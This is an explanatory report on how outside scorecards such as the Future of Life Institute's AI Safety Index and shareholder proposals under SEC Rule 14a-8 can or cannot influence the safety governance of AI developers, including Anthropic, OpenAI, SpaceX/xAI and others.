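# Outside ratings and shareholder votes on the safety governance of AI developers

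## Ratings, shareholder votes and who can use them at AI companies

Safety governance is the set of rules, bodies and powers an AI developer uses to decide whether a system is safe enough to build, use or release. Large developers usually publish part of it in a safety framework, a policy that lists the risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger level.

Suppose a developer's framework bars the release of any model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, unless certain safeguards are in place. Testers find that a new model could do this, but the safeguards are half finished and a competitor is about to launch. Whether the developer releases the model may depend on who makes the decision, which test results they see, whether the board can overrule them, and whether an employee who disagrees can safely tell anyone, all of which are part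 of safety governance.

Companies make most of these decisions in private. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026, its chief executive Dario Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as confidence in their safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Short of legislation or a lawsuit, outsiders can hold a company to such a promise mainly by rating it or, if they own shares in it, by voting.

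### Grades and votes

A rating is an outsider's judgement of a company, and anyone may publish one without the company's consent. Ratings of AI developers are usually scorecards, which publicly grade several companies on the same list of indicators, such as the quality of a whistleblowing policy. The rater chooses the indicators and their weights, and works largely from what the companies publish or agree to disclose. Companies have no obligation to cooperate with the rater or reply to its questions.

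Outsiders can vote only at companies where they can buy voting shares. Unlike a grade, a shareholder vote has formal standing, because a listed US company must count the votes and publish the result within four business days.

Some shareholder votes bind the company. Shareholders elect the directors, and they can also change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or, in some circumstances, remove a director. A shareholder proposal is a request to the company, written by a shareholder and put to a vote of all shareholders. The result is usually non-binding, or "precatory" in legal terms, which means the board may lawfully ignore it.

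State company law gives the board the power to run the business. A proposal that ordered directors to hold back a model would intrude on that power, and the company could leave it off the ballot as improper. A proposal that asks for a report on how the board decides to hold back models avoids the objection. Shareholder proposals therefore tend to be politely worded, even on the gravest subjects.

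Shareholders can escalate, or apply stronger pressure, when a board ignores them. A fund might start with a private letter, then file a proposal, then vote against the directors who disregarded it. An escalation threshold is a grade, vote share or event, chosen in advance, that triggers the stronger step.

### From filing to result

Shareholders submit most US proposals under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The rule lets a qualifying shareholder require the company to print an eligible proposal in its proxy statement, the document sent to all shareholders before the annual meeting, and on the proxy card, which serves as the ballot. This spares the shareholder the cost of preparing and distributing separate materials (Mondaq, *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*, 2026).

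A small shareholder can file a proposal. Under the thresholds the SEC set in 2020, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of the company's stock for three years, $15,000 for two, or $25,000 for one. Each person may file one proposal per meeting, of at most 500 words.

The company can then negotiate a withdrawal, print the proposal, or try to exclude it. Rule 14a-8 lists the permitted grounds for exclusion, some of which are procedural, such as a missed deadline. The ground that matters most for AI safety is "ordinary business", which covers the day-to-day management that shareholders are supposed to leave to executives. How a software company tests and releases its products sounds very much like ordinary business, and in February 2025 SEC staff withdrew earlier guidance that had favoured shareholders on exclusions. Even so, the ground has stopped few AI proposals so far. *The 2026 Proxy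 Season* (Zepralka, Perry and Walsh, 2026) found that on average 90% of AI proposals since 2024 had reached a vote, compared with roughly 70% of proposals on all subjects in 2026.

A company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal used to ask SEC staff for a "no-action" letter. The staff gave a view on whether the exclusion was sound, which both sides generally treated as final. On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop giving such views for the coming season, with one narrow exception, citing a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown. A company still had to give notice, but if it stated that it had a proper basis for exclusion, the staff would send a letter of "no objection". A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) likens the arrangement to a rubber stamp. By Zepralka and colleagues' count, companies had filed about 191 notices by June 2026,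 and 158 of them had received such a letter.

Companies generally did not rush to use their new freedom to exclude shareholder proposals, but Amazon's record should worry proponents. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025. SEC staff agreed to five of the exclusions, proponents withdrew three proposals, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

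A shareholder who thinks a company improperly excluded a proposal can now only go to court. Six did so in the 2026 season, after half a century with almost no such litigation. A&O Shearman count three settlements, two cases that the company essentially won and one win for the proponent. In one settlement, AT&T agreed to print a proposal on workforce data soon after several New York pension funds sued. A pension fund can afford such a lawsuit more easily than a person with $2,000 of stock.

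Once a proposal is on the ballot, the board prints its recommendation beside it, almost always to vote against. Proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, then advise investors how to vote, and many funds with thousands of meetings to cover rely on them. Federal officials are also challenging their role. An executive order of December 2025 told the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers, and in January 2026 a senior SEC official questioned whether an investment adviser who routinely follows proxy advisers' standard recommendations is meeting its duty to clients.

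Zepralka and colleagues found that only 36 of the 425 shareholder proposals put to a vote by June 2026 won a majority. Shareholders can resubmit a failed proposal in a later year if it drew enough support.

### Whose votes the count contains

A proposal can receive a low vote even when most investors outside the company support it. Many technology companies have dual-class shares, which means that one class, usually held by the founders, carries more votes per share than the class sold to the public. If a founder holds 60 of a company's 100 votes and votes no, and 25 of the other 40 votes are in favour, the company reports 25% support. Independent support, which excludes the votes of founders and other insiders, is 62.5%.

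Independent support combines votes from outside shareholders who are not all equally free to object. Passive investors, typically index funds, own a share because an index contains it and cannot sell it in protest. They can still vote and talk to management, though the SEC has made talking to management riskier. In February 2025, SEC staff cast doubt on whether a large investor that presses management can keep using the short disclosure form meant for investors who do not seek to influence control. Zepralka and colleagues report that many passive investors changed how they engage with companies as a result.

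A captured holder is one whose vote management controls, or who depends on management and so is unlikely to oppose it. An employee with unsold stock may be captured, as may a supplier that has invested in its customer. Sometimes the control is explicit, as with a voting proxy, which is the authority to vote stock that somebody else owns. According to Financial Express, the figure for Amodei's holding in Anthropic's prospectus includes shares subject to voting proxies.

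### The proposal to abolish Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. The commission argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that it never had the authority to make the rule, because the role of shareholder proposals is a matter for state law and each company's governing documents. It also cites policy reasons, including the cost to companies and the small number of proposals that win a majority. A&O Shearman call the argument about authority "startling" because, if the rule exceeds the SEC's powers now, it presumably did so for some or all of the past eight decades.

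The rule stays in force until the SEC adopts a final version of its proposal, on which public comment closed on 20 November. A&O Shearman thinks a final decision is unlikely to affect the 2027 season. Adoption after that looks probable because, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes in *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), Republican appointees hold every seat on the commission. But the firm also expects strong opposition and possibly lawsuits. Opponents have turned to Congress. On 1 December, for example, the shareholder activist James McRitchie published *Lobby Day* (2026), a set of talking points for visits to legislators.

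The filing thresholds should stay the same for 2027, but accounts of the exclusion process conflict. A&O Shearman reports that the SEC will keep the 2026 arrangement. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026) describes an August announcement that staff would stop issuing even the "no objection" letters. Under either account, a proponent cannot count on an official to judge whether an exclusion is proper.

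If the rule is repealed, a shareholder could still raise a permissible proposal at the meeting, but would generally have to pay to send materials to the other shareholders. A linked amendment would weaken that route too. Currently, if a proponent solicits the holders of enough shares to carry a proposal, the company cannot use the proxies it has collected to vote on it. Under the amendment, the company could use each proxy unless the shareholder had ticked a box to forbid it, so shareholders who returned the card but overlooked the box would in effect be voting with the board.

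State law would have to fill the gap, but there is little of it. Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large companies are incorporated, has no statute or court decision on whether shareholders have any inherent right to present a non-binding proposal. Its bar association published a draft law in November 2026, which National Law Review's *Delaware Considers a Path for Shareholder Proposals* (2026) summarises. A single filer would need $250,000 of stock held for a year, or a group of up to ten would need $1 million between them. Companies worth less than $30 billion would be exempt, and those worth more than $100 billion would not have to print more than three proposals a year. Glass Lewis counts more than 175 proposals put to a vote at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta over the last five years, or nearly twelve per company per year. Under a limit of three, a proposal on AI safety would have to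 compete for a place with proposals on every other subject.

### Which developers are open to a vote

The table sets out the position in early December 2026. It covers votes by outside shareholders in the developer itself.

| Developer | Status | What outside shareholders can vote on | Who holds most of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Listed | Directors and proposals | Founders |
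| Meta | Listed | Directors and proposals | Founder |
| Microsoft | Listed | Directors and proposals | No single holder |
| Amazon | Listed | Directors and proposals | No single holder |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed since June 2026 | Directors and proposals, with a high bar for filing | Elon Musk |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Three of seven directors, and proposals | Seven co-founders; a trust elects the other four directors |
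| OpenAI | Private | Nothing | No public shareholders |

Of these seven, only Microsoft and Amazon are companies where outside shareholders could actually outvote the insiders.

The two newcomers have restricted outsiders in different ways. SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is incorporated in Texas, where companies can opt in to stricter rules for shareholder proposals. According to a Reuters report of May 2026, carried by The Standard, SpaceX shareholders would need $1 million of stock or 3% of the company to force a vote. At a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, 3% is more than $50 billion, so the $1 million test is the easier one to meet. It is 500 times the lowest federal threshold, and it is unclear how the Texas and federal rules fit together while the federal one, Rule 14a-8, remains in force. Bruce Herbert, an investor who has filed against Musk at Tesla, told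 Reuters that SpaceX had closed "the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously".

Anthropic's shareholders can submit proposals, but these have little chance of passing against the founders' wishes. The public buys Class A shares with one vote each. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses that a single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Those matters include shareholder proposals, Reuters noted in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust can elect a majority of the board without a public vote. Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares.

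OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, according to an Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). A confidential filing lets the regulator review a draft prospectus before the public sees it. The company later postponed the plan. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought it would be ready to go public in 2027, according to Sostav's Russian summary of a Reuters report, *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*. Until OpenAI goes public, nobody can use Rule 14a-8 to put a proposal to its shareholders. Outsiders can grade the company, or they can buy stock in Microsoft, which holds a large stake in OpenAI, and file a proposal there about what Microsoft does with that stake. Amazon and Alphabet shareholders have the same indirect route to Anthropic, since each company owns more than $100 billion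 of Anthropic stock.

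## Four views of what outside pressure can do

The value of grading an AI developer or filing a shareholder proposal depends on what outsiders can achieve, and people disagree about that. Some trust publicity to change companies, and others trust shareholders to do it. Anthropic's founders want to protect a safety-minded company from its shareholders. Others think only law will do much. Most state their view in a sentence or two, in an interview or a prospectus, without explaining the reasoning behind it.

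### Publicity

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a scorecard on which outside experts grade AI companies twice a year. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, says that competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety. It wants to offset this by making their safety practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Spelled out, the argument runs:

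1. Competition rewards an AI company for releasing early, and so for skimping on safety.
2. Outsiders struggle to tell a careful company from a careless one, because each describes its practices in its own terms.
3. Grades on a common list of indicators let them tell the difference.
4. Customers, recruits, investors and legislators will treat a badly graded company worse.
5. A company that expects this will improve its safety governance to avoid a bad grade.

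The weak point is the claim that anyone will treat a badly graded company worse. The institute wants to inform policymakers and the public, but a grade has little effect on a company until somebody acts on it. In the winter 2025 edition, xAI received a D. The following June its owner, SpaceX, raised $75 billion from investors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The D doesn't seem to have deterred them, though this isn't a clean test because they were buying a rocket maker as well as an AI developer. A month later xAI's grade fell to an F.

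There is better evidence that companies at least notice outside ratings. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the institute, said in *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously. By then, four of the five American companies were answering its survey, and Google had become more open about its whistleblower policy. Both are changes in what companies disclose, which they can make without delaying any models.

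### Ownership

Shareholders can vote, and they have money at stake. Open MIC, which campaigns for change at technology companies through their shareholders, ties its proposals to the belief that these companies perform better when they respect social interests and govern themselves well. Its *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023) lists among the group's causes a request that Alphabet disclose more about its algorithms and AI systems.

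Andrea Ranger of Trillium Asset Management makes a similar case about the AI race, which she describes as a moment when "disciplined, long-term decision-making matters most". Raimonde (2026), in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, quotes her on a set of proposals about data centres and greenhouse gases. Those proposals have nothing to do with dangerous models, but the reasoning carries over easily:

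1. An AI company's safety failures eventually cost it money, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.
2. Its shareholders bear that cost.
3. Long-term shareholders have more reason to weigh it than managers who are racing a competitor to the next release.
4. Boards respond when shareholders talk to them and vote, or escalate if that fails.
5. Shareholders should therefore do all of these things.

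Meta is the best recent support for the idea that failures cost money. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. It had spent years resisting shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The shareholders had identified a real financial risk but failed to get Meta to act on it, which counts against the claim that boards respond. However, Meta's founder can outvote everyone else, so the case is weak evidence about boards that could lose a vote.

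Companies sometimes won't talk to a proposal's supporters. Open MIC complained that neither Amazon nor Alphabet contacted it about any of the proposals it supported in 2023, although many companies open a dialogue when they receive one. Bruce Herbert's firm, Newground Social Investment, won 49% of the vote for a proposal at Tesla in November 2025. The Standard reported that he faulted SpaceX's rules for creating "a total lack of accountability", a complaint that assumes the ordinary rules create some.

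Other investors make more modest claims about what a vote can do. Kelly Poole of As You Sow, a nonprofit that filed some of the climate proposals, told Raimonde that the share of votes a proposal wins matters less than the chance to signal concern and educate other investors. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that alerting other investors to a risk can affect the share price. If they are right, a proposal that loses heavily could still do some good.

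A more serious problem with the argument is that shareholders bear the cost of ordinary failures, such as a settlement or a product recall, but only part of the cost of a catastrophe. They can lose no more than the value of their shares. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure against, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Without insurance, shareholders would lose their money first, and the victims or the public would bear any damages beyond what the company owned.

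Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion, roughly what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading. An early release would add $50 billion to its value but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that did $20 trillion of damage and bankrupted the company. The expected damage to everyone is $200 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only about $20 billion, which is less than the $50 billion gain. A shareholder who cared only about returns on this one stock would therefore vote against the safeguard that prevented the release.

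A pension fund that owns shares in nearly every large company has more to fear from an AI disaster, because it would also damage the fund's other holdings. But an investor with most of their money in one AI developer has a financial reason to want it to take more risk than the public should accept.

### Insulation

If shareholders want more risk than is safe, giving them power could make a careful company less careful. Anthropic designed its governance to guard against this. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The founders' majority shields the company from other shareholders, and the trustees who elect most of its board have no financial stake in it.

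Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the arrangement could lead to decisions that "conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", The Straits Times reported. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company may delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Anthropic has already chosen not to build image and video generators, partly to save computing power for safety work. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised not to bend to "either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported.

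Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find three beliefs behind such structures. They are critics of the idea, but their list is a fair statement of it:

1. A company should serve society as well as its investors.
2. Directors who owe their seats to investors will not do this.
3. People who do not answer to investors can represent society, if they have the power to overrule investors.

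The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for a process by which directors might fail society even when many shareholders care about it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review article, applies the idea to AI developers.

The process starts with a bidder who offers to buy a company at a high price and plans to raise profits by dropping its costly precautions. Suppose a shareholder with $10,000 of stock would gain $2,000 by selling. She would give up the $2,000 to keep the precautions, but the company has so many shareholders that her refusal has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of stopping the bid, so she sells. The others reason the same way and the bid succeeds. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect such a bid and drop the precautions themselves. Many directors also believe that the law obliges them to maximise the share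 price, so they can drop the precautions even without a bidder.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example. He told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it. That would have been true even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

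This is a good argument for protecting a company from takeovers, but a much weaker one for protecting it from shareholder proposals. The woman in the example gives up $2,000 if she refuses to sell, but she gives up nothing if she follows her conscience and votes for a report on safety testing, since her vote is unlikely to decide the outcome. Anthropic's structure does not distinguish between mergers and proposals, since the founders' majority decides both.

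The Harvard article expresses doubt that ordinary shareholders were the main danger. OpenAI's board had no shareholders to answer to when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. It still reinstated him within days, after employees threatened to leave in large numbers for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had invested billions in it. Many employees held equity, and the dismissal had put a planned sale of their shares at risk.

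The article calls such people and companies "superstakeholders", because they have a shareholder's interest in profit and can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or their servers. It labels its account of their motives as speculation, and employees may simply have wanted Altman back. But the episode shows that a board can be free of shareholders and still lose to people with a stake in the company's growth.

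Even if the insulation holds, somebody must use the freedom well, and this is the most doubtful part of the argument. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have let self-appointed guardians of a mission overrule profit-seeking investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then let the distributor keep selling the ice cream in Israel permanently, against the board's wishes. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors did something similar in 2023, when they nearly destroyed the company for the sake of safety and almost all of them lost their seats.

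Three companies, one of them an ice cream maker, are too few to prove much. The usual objection to guardians is also the opposite one, that they will be too timid. Gadinis points out that Anthropic's trustees cannot make everyday decisions. Trustees who disagree with the directors must go to the trouble of removing them, and may be unable to remove a majority. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

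Some investors favour founder control because they expect it to make them richer, a reason unrelated to safety. Joel Shulman, whose fund invests in SpaceX, told Reuters he would "rather have [Musk] making these decisions" because he thinks Musk is brilliant at building new things and creating wealth. On this view, outside shareholders would only get in the way, and anyone who dislikes the terms can decline to buy shares.

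But part of Musk's record comes from Tesla, where outside shareholders could challenge him and sometimes came close to winning, so that record is poor evidence that he does better without them. Declining to buy shares is also difficult. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said a portfolio manager who stays out of SpaceX risks trailing the market if the shares soar. And even if Musk is the best judge of how to build a company, that doesn't make him the best judge of whether a model is safe to release.

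### Compulsion

Tegmark, whose institute grades the companies, would like to see "an FDA for AI", modelled on the US agency that must approve new drugs. Companies would have to convince experts that a model was safe before selling it. He complains that AI is currently "less regulated than sandwiches", since a sandwich shop at least needs a health inspection. The argument for compulsion goes roughly like this:

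1. A company that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors that do not.
2. Ratings and votes cannot force all competitors to slow down together.
3. A company will therefore abandon a voluntary safeguard once it becomes costly enough.
4. A law can bind all the competitors at once, if inspectors or auditors check that they comply.

The history of AI companies' pledges to pause supports the first three premises. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to stop unilaterally if they approached certain danger levels. Fried and Reiter quote a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own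 but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise on listing day to take as long as safety requires.

Fried and Reiter conclude that, in general, one or two careful companies do little for society, because the others will rush to take the opportunities they give up. The Harvard article reaches a similar conclusion. It says that people who think AI seriously threatens society should not leave the problem to "private ordering", meaning the arrangements that companies and investors make among themselves.

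Some shareholder activists have reached this conclusion from experience. Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group, tried to hold banks and large polluters to their voluntary climate commitments. In May 2026 it announced that it was closing, having found that investor pressure "only works at the margins" without wider legal and regulatory action.

Advocates of compulsion say less about whether governments will pass a good law and enforce it. In December 2025, Kulp called the prospects for federal legislation dim, and the California law that had just passed required companies only to disclose safety information. Fried and Reiter doubt that governments can keep up with such a fast-moving technology. A US law would also not fully reach some foreign competitors, so careful American companies could still lose ground to them. Of the three companies that received an F in July 2026, DeepSeek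 is Chinese and Mistral is European.

Tegmark can consistently hold that grades improve companies somewhat and that only law will improve them enough. Grades may help bring about a law, since the institute wants policymakers to use them to tell real safety measures from empty commitments. The two positions would conflict only if companies used a respectable grade to argue that no law was necessary.

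Insulation can also substitute for a missing law. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the company's advisers, explains that the founders believed AI developers were not yet subject to the outside limits that constrain other powerful technologies. A founder who accepts that reasoning should want less insulation as the law improves.

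### Five questions that divide them

The conflict between ownership and insulation is harder to resolve, because one side wants to give shareholders more power and the other wants to take it away. Evidence on five questions would help to settle this and the other disagreements:

- Do ratings measure the right thing? If a company can earn a good grade with good paperwork, publicity will mostly produce paperwork, and the case for auditors who can look inside grows stronger.
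- Do companies respond to ratings? Publicity needs them to change how they decide on releases. Advocates of compulsion expect them to make the cheap changes and avoid the expensive ones.
- Do non-binding votes count? If boards ignore them, shareholders must rely on electing directors or selling their shares. If boards obey them, it matters a great deal whether shareholders want safety or speed.
- Who holds the votes? Founders with a majority can protect a safeguard from shareholders or protect a reckless decision from them. Index funds and business partners may have their own reasons not to object.
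- What should trigger a stronger step? An investor needs to know when to stop writing letters and oppose a director, and a regulator needs to know when a bad grade or a large protest vote justifies an investigation. If the threshold is too low, companies will face scrutiny over noise. If it is too high, the stronger step may come only after the harm.

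## How AI safety scorecards are made and what they report

To judge whether a rating measures good governance, it helps to know who decided on the grade and what evidence they had. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a good scorecard to examine because the institute publishes both the grades and the evidence it gave its graders. This fourth edition of the index covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral, and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

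### From evidence to grade

The institute chose the companies partly from a public leaderboard of AI models, as it stood on 11 April 2026. It looked for developers that had released highly capable models and were still investing in new ones. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, which probably explains why Mistral joined the list. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten, but the institute kept the company for one more edition.

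The index omits Microsoft and Amazon, the two listed American developers that no founder controls. Investors therefore can't cite a grade from it in proposals at the companies where those proposals would have the best chance of passing.

The institute groups 37 indicators into six domains. It kept 35 from the previous edition and added one on how companies respond to serious safety incidents and one on what they supply to armed forces.

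| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Highest grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside checks on them | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | F |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on standard safety tests, privacy, incidents, military use | B- (Anthropic) | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risks | B- (Anthropic) | F |
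| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblowing | B (Anthropic) | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation | B+ (Anthropic) | D- (DeepSeek, Mistral) |

The institute's staff gathered evidence on each indicator until 3 June 2026. Most of it was public, including company policies, research papers, news reports and the technical documents that developers publish with new models. The staff also wrote a guide to Chinese regulation for the graders. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments than American ones, perhaps partly because the state regulates them more directly, and the institute let the graders decide how much allowance to make for that.

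On 20 April the institute also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions about things they rarely disclose. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. xAI had answered the survey for the previous edition, and Meta had not. Answering earns a company some credit because taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

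Nearly half the questions are about whistleblowing. Others cover who tested the company's latest model before release, how much access the testers had, whether they could publish their findings, and what precautions the company takes when its own staff use a new model. Most questions are multiple choice, and companies can skip any they don't want to answer. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions by choosing an option for "no changes since last year".

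The institute publishes the companies' answers. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its latest model only after employees across the company had begun using it. It also listed the testers with which it had no financial ties: the American and British government institutes for AI testing, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Google DeepMind said that it pays its outside testers, but never on condition that they reach a particular conclusion.

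The Future of Life Institute then sent the evidence to seven reviewers, who volunteered their time, according to its summary of the index. Five are professors who work on AI, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. The other two are Robert Trager, who researches AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise.

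The reviewers read the evidence for a whole domain and give each company a single letter grade for it, rather than marking the 37 indicators one by one. The institute supplies a short description of each grade. For governance, a C means "basic accountability mechanisms; limited clarity or inconsistent application", and an A requires clear and enforceable accountability at every level. The standards are absolute, so in principle all the companies could get an A, or all could fail.

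The institute does not tell reviewers how much weight to give each indicator, so one might focus on a company's legal structure and another on how it treats employees who complain. This can make the reviews uneven. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military use, but reviewers explicitly took this into account only for Anthropic.

The institute converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total regardless of how many indicators it has, so one governance indicator carries, on average, two and a half times the weight of one information-sharing indicator.

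Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so a reader can't tell whether they all considered a company with a C mediocre or were split between high and low grades. The reviewers did disagree about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some thought there was little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

### The grades

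The table gives the overall result, the governance grade and the grade for safety frameworks. The winter scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Overall grade | Score, summer 2026 | Score, winter 2025 | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Answered 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | B | B- | Yes |
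| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C- | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F | No |

Only Meta's score rose between the two editions. DeepSeek's fell the most, by 0.55, and xAI's fell by 0.52. Meta had started answering the survey and xAI had stopped, so some of the change in their scores may reflect how much information the reviewers had.

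The governance domain is narrower than its name suggests, because three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing. They cover whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth covers whether the company's legal form and ownership allow it to put safety ahead of profit.

Who can approve or stop a release is at least as important to safety governance, but it is graded under safety frameworks. Reviewers of that domain found that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind has no clear decision-maker on the safety of its most advanced models. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and xAI's does not establish who decides. An investor who wants to know whether anyone at these companies could stop a dangerous release would learn more from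 the safety framework grade than from the governance grade.

The evidence on corporate structure for six of the nine companies is little more than a note that they are for profit. According to its entry, xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024 and was still claiming it in court a year later. OpenAI's entry describes the nonprofit foundation that controls the company and oversees its safety practices through a committee.

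Anthropic got the only B for governance. Its entry describes the trust but doesn't mention that the co-founders hold a majority of the vote. The institute finished collecting evidence five months before Anthropic's shares began trading, so investors who rely on the grade are using outdated information about who controls the company.

The institute's own staff score the quality of whistleblowing policies, using a much more mechanical method than the reviewers. They score each policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items in five groups: how people can report a concern, how the company protects them, how it investigates, how it checks that the system works, and whether the policy covers concerns specific to AI. If they can find no information on an item, they give it a zero. They then average the scores of the five groups.

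Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company scored above 1.0. Companies with similar totals can have quite different policies. Anthropic got full marks on whether investigators can communicate with an anonymous whistleblower, but none on whether the company promises to acknowledge a report within seven days. OpenAI's marks on those two items were the reverse. No company got any marks on whether it watches for retaliation in the year after an investigation.

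Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a B, a C and a C- for governance, although their policies scored about the same. The other indicators must account for most of the difference. The reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable, for example, but objected that the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

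### Why OpenAI's grade fell

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in winter to C in summer, which suggests that the company got worse at safety. Readers need to know the cutoff between the two grades to judge how much worse.

The institute uses the American grade-point system, in which a B is worth 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and a C 2.0. It does not state how it turns an average back into a letter, but its overall grades are consistent with treating each value as the minimum score for that letter. This holds for all nine grades in summer 2026, all eight in winter 2025 and all seven in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The institute cannot be choosing the letter with the nearest value, because Anthropic got a C+ with an average of 2.66, which is closest to a B-.

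A company therefore needs at least 2.30 on a scale that runs to 4.3 to get a C+. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in winter to 2.28 in summer, just below that cutoff.

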